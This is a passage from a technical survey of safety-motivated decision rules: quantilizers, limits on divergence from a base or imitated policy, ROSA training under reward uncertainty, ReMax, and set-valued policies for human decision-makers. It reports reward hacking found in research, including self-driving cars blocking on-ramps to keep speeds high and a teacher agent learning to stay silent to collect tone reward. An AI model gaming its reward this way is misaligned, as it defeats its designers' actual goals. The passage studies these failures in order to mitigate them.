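The designer supplies a base distribution $\pi_0$, such as the actions people take in the same situation, and a utility function $U$ that may leave out some costs. The agent ranks the actions by $U$ and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. Starting with the highest-ranked action, it gives each one probability $\pi_0(a)/q$ until the probabilities add up to 1, and the last action gets whatever remains. With $q = 1$, the agent samples from $\pi_0$ itself. As $q$ shrinks, it approaches an agent that maximises $U$ over the actions that have positive probability under $\pi_0$.

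No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a cost that $U$ omits, and let $\pi_q$ be the quantilizer's policy. Then

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac1q \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a),$$

so the expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base. The proof uses nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. The bound holds even if the highest costs fall on exactly the actions that look best.

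Suppose there are 1,000 actions, equally likely under the base distribution, whose apparent utilities are the integers from 1 to 1,000. The action that looks best has a hidden cost of 1,000, and the others have none.

| Policy | Apparent utility | Hidden cost | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base distribution | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.045$ | 978 | 22.2 | 955.8 |
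| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximiser | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

With $q = 0.1$, the agent draws from the top 100 actions. If the costly action is among them, the agent picks it 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% under the base distribution. If it ranks lower, the agent never picks it. The bound limits only the expected cost, so an agent that picks the costly action still incurs the full 1,000.

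### Why no other policy does better

Suppose a designer accepts only policies whose expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base policy $\pi_0$, for every possible non-negative cost. Taylor proved that the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected utility among these policies. An acceptable policy cannot give any action $a$ a probability above $\pi_0(a)/q$, because the whole cost might fall on that action and break the limit. Under these caps, an agent maximises expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as allowed until all of it is assigned, which is what a quantilizer does.

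Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, presents this as a worst-case problem, like the game against an unknown reward. If the expected hidden cost of the base is at most $k$, the quantilizer guarantees a true expected utility of at least

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,U(a) - \frac{k}{q},$$

and with the best choice of $q$ no policy has a higher guarantee. In the example $k = 1$, and the best $q$ is 0.045.

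This guarantee requires randomising. A deterministic agent takes one action with certainty, 1,000 times as often as the base does. A hidden cost of 1,000 could fall on that action, so the agent's guarantee is at most 0 whichever action it picks. Copying the base guarantees 499.5. If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the base may assign probability zero to every exact action, and a deterministic agent then has no guarantee. Carey points out that this also applies to methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour.

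The theorem allows the utility function to overestimate an action but never to underestimate one. Suppose instead that each of the 900 lower-ranked actions has a hidden benefit of 100 and each of the top 100 has a hidden cost of 900. These effects cancel out under the base. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ draws only from the top 100, so it loses 900 every time. The expected cost rises from 90 to 900, as the bound permits, but the quantilizer gets none of the benefits that offset the cost under the base. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's results, warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the base gives any guarantee.

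Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards, training them to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest. In a hopping task, the flawed reward favoured leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the reward maximiser in all three games. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee covered only the third game, a pinball simulation in which the hidden term was always a penalty. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for avoiding maximisation than for choosing quantilizers over imitation.

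### Quantilizing each step or the whole policy

In an MDP, an agent can quantilize at every step or once over whole policies. Quantilizing at every step can make each action up to $1/q$ times as likely, so a sequence of $T$ actions can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely.

Suppose the base policy tosses a fair coin between two actions at each of 20 steps. One of the 1,048,576 possible sequences has a hidden cost of 1,048,576 and the others have none, so the base policy's expected cost is 1. If the next action in the costly sequence always looks slightly better than the alternative, an agent that quantilizes every step with $q = 0.5$ is certain to produce that sequence and incur the full cost. An agent that quantilizes once over whole sequences with the same $q$ has an expected cost of at most 2.

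The stricter limit also reduces the agent's utility. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its utility is their sum, and the base picks uniformly. Quantilizing each number with $q = 0.5$ gives an average utility of 1.5 and can multiply the hidden cost by 4. Quantilizing the pair with $q = 0.5$ gives 1.33 and can only double the cost. Dividing this limit of 2 evenly between the two choices, with $q = 0.71$ for each, gives 1.29, slightly less than quantilizing the pair, because the agent cannot accept a low first number in exchange for a high second one.

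Quantilizing each step is acceptable if the hidden cost is a sum of per-step costs and the agent's actions do not affect later situations. The expected cost of each step, and therefore the total, then rises by a factor of at most $1/q$. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this idea to MDPs by adding a penalty term to the reward. With ordinary discounting, some memoryless policy is optimal for the new objective, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, as with an ordinary MDP.

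A different multi-step version deals with rewards that are wrong in a few states. Suppose there are 100 states, the agent can stay in any of them, and one shows a false reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), the agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward meets a threshold, which the paper's formula sets at 0.9 here. If the observed rewards are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, about ten states qualify and at most one is false, so the average true reward is at least about 0.81. A maximiser might go straight to the false state and earn nothing. The guarantee can be much weaker if the agent has to travel between high-reward states, because it then spends only a small fraction of its time in them.

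### Choosing the base and the fraction

Since the bound is relative to the base, it offers little protection if the base is dangerous. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ may cause it once in a thousand. A uniform distribution over everything the agent could do is an especially doubtful base, because nobody has reason to trust it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses a quantilizer with a uniform base, among other decision rules.

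MIRI replies that the base should make dangerous strategies rare. This also answers an older objection to agents that settle for good enough results, that such an agent might get them by building a maximiser. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the base rarely does. But if one base action in 10,000 launches an unrestricted maximiser, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may do so 1% of the time, which could still be far too often.

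The base distribution may also lack good actions. If it gives a brilliant plan a probability of one in a billion, the agent can choose that plan reliably only with $q$ near one billionth, and the bound then permits a billionfold increase in hidden costs. Taylor accepted this loss because avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces risks as well as benefits. She also suggested requiring low impact only within a chosen domain, so that the agent could still have large effects elsewhere.

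A small $q$ also takes a lot of computation. As a simple approximation, the agent can draw $N$ actions from the base and take the one with the highest utility. It can only choose an action it has drawn, so each action becomes at most $N$ times as likely as under the base, the same cap as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/N$. In the 1,000-action example, the best of ten draws has an average apparent utility of 910, compared with 950.5 for exact quantilization. To match a $q$ of one billionth, the agent would need a billion draws. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

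Choosing $q$ requires an estimate of $k$, the base's expected hidden cost. Records of past behaviour can help, because they may show the total harm even if nobody knows which actions caused it. A moderate error in the estimate can still leave a useful guarantee. If $k$ is 10 in the example, the best $q$ is 0.14 and guarantees 859. A designer who wrongly assumed $k = 1$ and set $q = 0.045$ would still be guaranteed 756, well above the 490.5 from copying the base. The estimate is least reliable for disasters too rare to appear in the records.

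### Other limits on divergence from a base policy

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is an alternative to the KL divergence. It averages the ratio $\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)$ under the new policy and subtracts 1. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so $\chi^2$ penalises very large ratios much more.

In the 1,000-action example, the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of 2.3, a $\chi^2$ divergence of 9 and an expected hidden cost of 10. Another policy with the same $\chi^2$ divergence could take the costly action 9.6% of the time, for an expected cost of 96, and one with the same KL divergence could take it 43% of the time, for an expected cost of 432.

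*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses $\chi^2$ divergence to study reward hacking. It defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times under normal driving. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, which keeps motorway traffic fast and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

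Let $G$ be a policy's gain in true return over the base, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward under the base, and let $\tilde G$ be the same quantity for the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the two policies' state-action frequencies after rescaling each set to add up to 1. Unlike Taylor's bound, this one allows the proxy to underestimate as well as overestimate.

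In the 1,000-action example, the correlation between apparent and true utility is 0.994, yet maximising apparent utility gives a net utility of 0. For the quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, the formula guarantees a net utility of 857, and the actual value is 940.5. If the correlation were only 0.8, the formula would not guarantee any improvement over the base. The designer also has to know the correlation, but a random sample of 300 base actions misses the costly one 74% of the time. The correlation then appears to be exactly 1, so no penalty seems necessary.

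Laidlaw and colleagues compare state-action frequencies because small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step left typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in the true return. A limit on state-action frequencies can give this guarantee because expected return is linear in those frequencies. Unless the state recorded the whole history, however, such a limit would not necessarily prevent the costly 20-step sequence in the coin example, because its cost depends on that history.

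In the diabetes simulation, the base policy had a true return of −72.6 thousand, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. A KL penalty on action probabilities gave −73.4 thousand, no better than the base. A $\chi^2$ penalty on state-action frequencies gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. Frequency penalties also did better than action-probability penalties in simulations of traffic and pandemic control. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the weight in some other way. But the frequency penalties performed well over a wider range of weights.

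When a language model writes a single reply, the two kinds of limit are equivalent, and only the choice of divergence matters. In this setting, the $\chi^2$ penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. Training without a penalty scored only 9.16.

### When the base is a learned imitator

Developers rarely have the trusted policy, so they train a program to imitate it and then limit the agent's divergence from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this may not keep the agent close to the people being imitated. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.001. An agent identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite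 divergence from the people. A quantilizer that uses the imitator as its base, with $q = 0.1$, could take the action 1% of the time.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator. It considers every computer program that might be producing the people's actions, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates by Bayes' rule. For a program that predicts people well, there is a longer program that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on outputs actions that nearly maximise the agent's utility. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so if the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the imitator still gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.

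After the event, an agent can follow the maximising policy with a total KL divergence of about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues and however well the people behaved. The extra length $\Delta$ is small if the utility function and the event are simple to describe. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. A quantilizer over whole policies is partly protected, because it can make the switch reliably only if the imitator gives the switch a probability of about $q$ or more.

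No program can compute this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher who received more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text). A quantilizer with $q$ of about 1 in 22,000 has a KL divergence of 10 nats.

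The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget early in the conversation to establish this silence, and continuing it used little more of the budget. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations people would collect for training. The agent therefore probably diverged further from human behaviour than one would expect from its budget. Another language model that compared transcripts preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

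In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, even though its average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence. For much the same reason, quantilizing each step can be dangerous even when quantilizing a whole policy is not. Silence was a simple behaviour that happened to score well with this reward, but the experiment did not test whether policies that nearly maximise reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

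Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action its lowest probability under any plausible model of the people. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the imitator uses 0.2 and 0.4. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how often people take an action. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. Similarly, a quantilizer that keeps each action's probability within $1/q$ times the imitator's also keeps it within $1/q$ times the people's.

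The agent may have to ask for help often at first, but the probability of asking tends to zero over time. Computing the pessimistic imitator exactly is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant explanation of the data.

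## Several attempts at a task whose reward is uncertain

A language model can answer the same question several times, and a user or a test program can then keep the best answer. If the model does not know which answer the user wants, repeating one answer wastes the extra attempts. So even an agent that assigns a probability to every possible reward and maximises an expected value has a reason to randomise.

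GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from New York University and Google DeepMind, turn this into a training objective called Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). It draws $n$ answers independently from one policy, draws one reward function $R$ from a distribution $\rho$, and counts only the best answer:

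$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\left[\max_{i} R(Y_i)\right].$$

The distribution $\rho$ may represent users with different tastes, several acceptable readings of a request, or doubts about a learned reward.

### Two draws without coordination

Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions. Answer A is right under one and B under the other. The policy gets two draws.

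| How the two answers arise | Chance that at least one is right |
| --- | --- |
| Always A | 50% |
| A fair coin for each answer | 75% |
| One A and one B | 100% |

Choosing by coin flip fails only when both attempts pick the same wrong answer. The coin flip partly substitutes for coordination. If the attempts were labelled "first" and "second", a deterministic rule could assign A to one and B to the other.

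With $m$ equally likely rewards, each with a different right answer, a policy that gives answer $i$ probability $p_i$ succeeds with probability

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right].$$

Each term rises more slowly as $p_i$ grows, so moving probability from a more likely answer to a less likely one raises the total until all the probabilities are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that this even spread, $p_i = 1/m$, is the unique optimum for any $n \ge 2$. With ten possible rewards and ten draws, the even spread succeeds 65% of the time and a deterministic policy succeeds 10% of the time. Coordinating the ten answers so that none repeats guarantees success.

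Small changes to the set-up remove the advantage. With a single draw, every mixture of A and B succeeds half the time. If a different user judges each answer, so that the reward function changes between draws, every mixture, including "always A", succeeds 75% of the time. If both answers have to be right, as when a patient receives two treatments and either could do harm, "always A" succeeds half the time and the coin succeeds only a quarter of the time. ROSA therefore suits tasks in which the uncertainty persists across attempts and someone can recognise and discard the failures.

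Uncertainty about the reward is also essential. Developers train language models on pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, or on max@k, its counterpart for numerical rewards. According to *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), they do this because training for a single correct answer tends to reduce variety, which lowers pass@k. But if the reward is known, a policy that always gives the same correct answer also has a perfect pass@k.

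Pass@k training can still preserve variety if it includes a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong answers, such training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty that adapts to the difficulty of the question, because a small rise in the success rate $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For $k=8$, this factor is 5.6 when the model succeeds 5% of the time and 0.06 when it succeeds half the time, so the penalty has relatively more influence on easier questions.

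### Giving credit to each answer

Policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make well-rewarded answers more likely. ROSA samples $m$ reward functions and estimates the direction of improvement as

$$\hat g = \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\max_j R_k(Y_j)-\max_{j\ne i}R_k(Y_j)\right]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y_i).$$

The last factor is the change in parameters that makes answer $Y_i$ more likely. The bracket is the credit for that answer, the amount by which the best reward would fall without it. If the two draws are A and B, each is the only success under one of the rewards and gets an average credit of 1/2. If both draws are A, removing one doesn't change the best reward, so neither gets any credit. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many samples is the true gradient.

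The number of draws affects how easily training finds the optimum, although it doesn't change the optimum itself when the rewards are equally likely. For $n$ draws and $m$ rewards, the curvature of the objective at the optimum is proportional to $n(n-1)(1-1/m)^{n-2}$. With four rewards, this expression is 2 for two draws, about 10 for eight and about 0.2 for 32. With 32 draws, even a rather uneven policy nearly always produces all four answers, so making it more even improves the objective very little. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest using fewer than $2m$ draws.

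They also prove that the even spread is optimal for any score that rises with the number of right answers, as long as each extra right answer adds less than the one before. One such score, which they call softmax, is an average of the rewards that gives higher ones more weight.

### How the spread relates to the beliefs

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the resulting diversity as calibrated to the uncertainty about the reward. This is exactly true with two rewards and two draws. Suppose A is right with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the policy chooses A with probability $p$. Extra probability on A helps only if A is right and the other draw is B, which has probability $0.7(1-p)$. Extra probability on B helps only if B is right and the other draw is A, which has probability $0.3p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.7$, so the best policy chooses A with the same probability that A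 is right.

It no longer does so with three rewards. In general, let $\alpha_i$ be the probability that answer $i$ is right, and let $w_i = \alpha_i^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is larger for less probable answers. The best policy uses only the $k$ most probable answers and chooses answer $i$ among them with probability

$$p_i = 1-(k-1)\,\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_k},$$

where $k$ is the largest number for which $p_k$ is positive. The table applies this to beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

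| Number of attempts | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Three | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Ten | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| As many as it takes | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

With two draws, the policy chooses C only 3% of the time, even though C has a 20% chance of being right. If the beliefs were 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the policy would never choose C. With more draws, the probabilities become nearly equal, because most extra attempts on A would repeat earlier ones.

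The last row is for an agent that keeps guessing until it succeeds, without remembering its failures. As in the clothing-label example, the best probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the beliefs. Snider (2010), in *Optimal random search for a single hidden target*, derives the same rule for searches in continuous space and on networks. If a target is at one site with probability 0.99 and at another with probability 0.01, a searcher that chooses sites with those same probabilities needs two looks on average, while one that follows the square-root rule needs 1.2.

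GX-Chen and colleagues also claim that ROSA achieves diversity without sacrificing expected reward, which is true when the candidate answers are equally likely to be right, but not in general. If answer A is believed to be right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, the best policy for two draws has a 0.79 chance of at least one success, compared with 0.70 for "always A". But the chance that any single answer is right falls from 0.70 to 0.58, so a user who sees only one answer is worse off.

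### Experiments with conflicting rewards and noisy judges

In the simplest experiment, a small neural network continued a sequence of integers. One reward function gave 1 if all the new integers had the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The second reward function was the negative of the first. The average reward was therefore zero for every output, and the network learned nothing from ordinary policy-gradient training, with or without a diversity bonus. With ROSA, it learned to produce both same-parity and opposite-parity outputs. A single output satisfied a given reward function about half the time. Because the average reward carries no information here, the experiment does not show how much ROSA would help on ordinary tasks.

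A second toy task had six reward functions with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, each with its own best action for every input. With a small entropy bonus, ordinary training settled on the best actions for the reward with the highest weight. With a large bonus, it also chose many actions that were bad under all six rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues report that ROSA chose all the best actions in proportion to the weights of their rewards. Where these actions are well separated, the formula for eight draws predicts probabilities of about 0.25, 0.20 and 0.12 for weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which are close to proportional but more even.

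They then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Each of four reward functions accepted only correct answers within a different range of lengths, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA, with eight draws per problem, produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall as ordinary training did.

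The sample answers show that extra length can satisfy these rewards without making an explanation more useful. When asked to simplify $(1+2i)6-3i$, the trained model gave one solution of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The long one reaches the result in its first few lines, then repeats the calculation several times and adds general remarks about complex numbers.

The last experiment gave each problem a panel of eight judges. Each judge accepted only answers that matched its own target. Of the eight targets, 6, 3 or 1 were correct, and the model was not told which. ROSA handled the wrong judges better than ordinary training did. It also outperformed two pessimistic methods, one that uses the lowest of the eight rewards and one that uses their mean minus their standard deviation. After training with these judges, ROSA models also had a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a set of harder, unseen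 competition problems.

The comparison with the pessimistic methods is weak evidence, because these methods cannot work in most of the settings. If even one judge has a wrong target, no answer satisfies all eight judges, so every answer's lowest reward is 0. If three judges are right, a correct answer has a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so it scores below an answer that every judge rejects. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative. When only one judge is right and the wrong targets all differ, no method can identify the correct answer from the rewards alone. A model that spread its answers evenly over the eight targets would still find the correct one within eight attempts 66% of the time, whereas a model that settled on one target would be right one time in eight.

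### Other ways to vary a language model's answers

A diversity bonus rewards answers for differing from one another. One common version multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other draws that differ from it. Suppose answers A and B are correct and C is wrong. For ROSA, suppose there are four draws and two equally likely reward functions, one that accepts only A and one that accepts only B.

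| Policy | Average accuracy | Score with diversity bonus | ROSA score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| A and B a quarter each, half C | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Half A, half B | 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The diversity bonus ranks a policy that is wrong half the time above one that is always right. GX-Chen and colleagues object to this and say that ROSA ranks suboptimal policies correctly. Replacing wrong answers with right ones always raises the score under ROSA, but not under the bonus. However, the third row shows that ROSA can also rank a less accurate policy above a more accurate one. That is reasonable if half the users want A and half want B, since "always A" then never satisfies those who want B, but it is a defect if any correct answer is acceptable.

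Other methods multiply the average reward of a set of answers by a measure of the set's diversity. In the same example, if diversity is measured by the average distance between answers, the best policy gives the wrong answer about 9% of the time. *Poly-EPO* (2026) gives a bonus to whole sets of answers and defends it as a way to explore during training. In its framework, strict pass@k training would always penalise attempts with a wrong final answer, even though a novel wrong attempt may lead to a better method later.

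An entropy bonus handles exact ties well. With a weight of 0.1, it splits the probability almost evenly between A and B and gives C only one chance in 44,000. However, it is very sensitive to small differences in reward. If B's reward is 0.9 instead of 1, the policy picks A 73% of the time with the same weight, and with a weight of 0.01 it picks B only about once in 22,000 answers. ROSA with two draws picks A 53% of the time in this case, because B is still the only answer that gets any reward under its own reward function.

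ROSA needs more information than an entropy bonus, which requires only the original reward, or a diversity bonus, which requires a measure of difference. It needs a distribution of reward functions. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers wrote these functions themselves. For an ambiguous request from a real user, a designer would have to estimate them, and errors in the estimate would change which answers the model gives.

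Some methods instead specify the spread of answers directly. *GFlowRL* (2026) aims to give answers probabilities proportional to an exponential function of the reward. A policy with these probabilities is also optimal under an entropy bonus. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) aims to make them proportional to the reward itself, by reducing the reward for outcomes already common in a batch. *MaD-RL* (2026) lets the user choose the target distribution, such as a certain mixture of languages. This is simpler than ROSA when the designer already knows which mixture they want.

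### ReMax and exploration

In 2022, Koyamada and colleagues proposed ReMax, which scores an agent by the best of several tries. For a single decision, ReMax is the same objective as ROSA with the maximum. But ReMax uses randomness to help an agent explore during training, whereas ROSA is meant to produce a policy that stays random afterwards.

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, show that ReMax also responds to the size of uncertain rewards. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 2. Another gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and its reward is the same on every try. The second action's average reward is only 1, but with two tries the best policy chooses it 31% of the time, because if it gives 0, the other try can still earn 2. With an entropy bonus, the best policy depends only on the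 average rewards, so it would choose the second action no more often than one that always gave 1.

An agent that can update its beliefs after each choice gradually stops randomising. In *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits*, Tong, Komiyama and colleagues (2026) study an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with noisy rewards, each time using the ReMax policy for its current beliefs. They prove that if the agent imagines two tries and the actions' average rewards all differ, its total shortfall from always choosing the best action grows at the slowest possible rate in the long run. In their experiments, imagining more tries did not reliably reduce the shortfall.

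For MDPs, Nishimori and colleagues apply the objective separately in each state, using the highest Q-value among $M$ hypothetical action choices. Their algorithm, RePPO, also allows fractional values of $M$. On four simplified Atari games, it worked best with $M$ between 1.2 and 1.4 and scored higher than PPO with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, a larger survival game, RePPO earned 11.87% of the maximum reward, about the same as the best PPO version with an entropy bonus (11.85%) and more than PPO without one (9.31%).

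These results support randomising only during training, because in the Atari tests the researchers ran each trained agent with its most likely action in every state. RePPO also relies on fluctuations in its estimated Q-values during training rather than an explicit model of uncertainty. If the Q-values were fixed, the best policy would be deterministic, and setting the number of tries above one would only slow convergence to it.

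### When each attempt takes many steps

The theorems of GX-Chen and colleagues cover single decisions, in which the model receives a question, gives a complete answer and receives a reward. They extend to longer tasks if the environment is deterministic and the agent draws a whole deterministic policy before each attempt, since each policy then counts as a single action.

An agent that randomises at every step, rather than once at the start, may lose the benefit, as in the binary tree of Ghosh and colleagues. In a tree with ten levels of choices, an agent with two attempts succeeds 75% of the time if it tosses one coin at the top on each attempt and keeps to that direction, but about 0.2% of the time if it tosses a coin at every level.

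When the environment is random, randomising can help even if the agent knows the reward function, because the expected best of several returns depends on more than their average. Suppose the agent has two attempts. A safe policy always earns 1, while a risky one earns 3 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise, independently on each attempt. The expected best return is 1 for two safe attempts and 1.31 for two risky ones, but 1.36 if the agent chooses the risky policy with probability 0.73 each time.

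Koyamada and colleagues' original version of ReMax counts actual returns in this way. It uses a simulator that can go back to an earlier state and try a different continuation, and it scores the resulting tree of attempts by its best branch. The later version compares Q-values, which already average over the environment's randomness, so it would compare 1 with 0.75 and always choose the safe policy.

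## Offering a set of near-optimal actions to a human decision-maker

An agent with several good options can also follow a set-valued policy, which lists a set of actions for each state, and leave the choice to a person. The designer must ensure that the outcome is good enough whichever listed action the person picks. *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2008) proposed such policies for systems that advise doctors. A doctor may know about side effects, costs or a patient's wishes that the reward function leaves out, and may not accept a program that names a single treatment.

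### What a list guarantees

Let $\Pi(s)$ be the set of actions that the policy lists in state $s$, with at least one action in every state. Its worst-case value is the expected return if the person always makes the worst permitted choice:

$$V^\Pi(s) = \min_{a \in \Pi(s)} Q^\Pi(s,a), \qquad Q^\Pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\Pi(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation with a minimum in place of the maximum. To compute the worst-case value $V^\Pi$, we remove the unlisted actions, reverse the sign of every reward, solve the resulting MDP in the usual way, and reverse the sign of the answer. Since this is an ordinary MDP, the most harmful way of choosing is deterministic and memoryless. The guarantee therefore also covers people who choose at random or take the past into account.

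A policy is $\epsilon$-optimal if

$$V^\Pi(s) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,V^*(s) \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Suppose a task has two stages and no discounting. The first stage pays 10 or 9.2, the second pays 10 or 9.6, and the tolerance is 5%. The best total is 20, so the person must be sure of at least 19 from the start, and at least 9.5 from the second stage.

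| Stages that offer the lesser option | Worst total | Meets the floor of 19? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 20 | Yes |
| First only | 19.2 | Yes |
| Second only | 19.6 | Yes |
| Both | 18.8 | No |

Either stage can offer its lesser option, but not both. (The second stage could never offer 9.2, which is below its own floor of 9.5.)

A designer therefore cannot build the lists one state at a time from the optimal Q-values, because those values assume perfect choices later on. The first-stage action with reward 9.2 has a Q-value of 19.2, and the second-stage action with reward 9.6 has a Q-value of 9.6. Each action passes when checked separately, but taking both gives a total of 18.8, which breaks the guarantee.

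The decision-maker can lose the entire reward if the process returns to the same state. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient now for a reward of 10 or wait one step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Waiting once and then treating is worth 9.9, which is within 5% of the best value. But if waiting is offered at every step, the doctor may wait forever and receive no reward.

In the two-stage task, the designer could avoid the conflict by making the second list depend on the first choice. Someone who took 10 at the first stage could then choose between 10 and 9.6, while someone who took 9.2 would be offered only 10. Lists that depend only on the state can do this if the state records the earlier choice.

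### The conservative policy

A cautious designer can assume that the person will get only the guaranteed minimum after the current step. An action then qualifies if

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,(1-\epsilon)V^*(s') \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)V^*(s).$$

Whether an action passes does not depend on what else is listed, so exactly one policy lists all the actions that pass. Milani Fard and Pineau call it the conservative policy. In the example, it lists both options at the second stage but only the option worth 10 at the first, because $9.2 + 9.5 = 18.7$ is below 19.

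The rule can be stricter than necessary. If the first stage also offered 9.4, the rule would score it at 18.9 and reject it, although the worst total that could follow is $9.4 + 9.6 = 19$.

Milani Fard and Pineau look for policies to which no action can be added without breaking the guarantee. They state that every such policy contains the conservative one, but the two-stage example shows otherwise. A policy that offers 10 and 9.2 at the first stage and only 10 at the second cannot be extended, yet it lacks the conservative policy's second-stage 9.6. This error can affect the result, because their search normally starts from the conservative policy. If the first stage instead has rewards of 10, 9.3 and 9.2, the largest acceptable policy offers all three there and only 10 at the second stage, for a total of four actions. A search that starts from the conservative policy already includes 9.6,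 so it cannot add 9.3 or 9.2 and stops at three actions.

### Finding the longest lists

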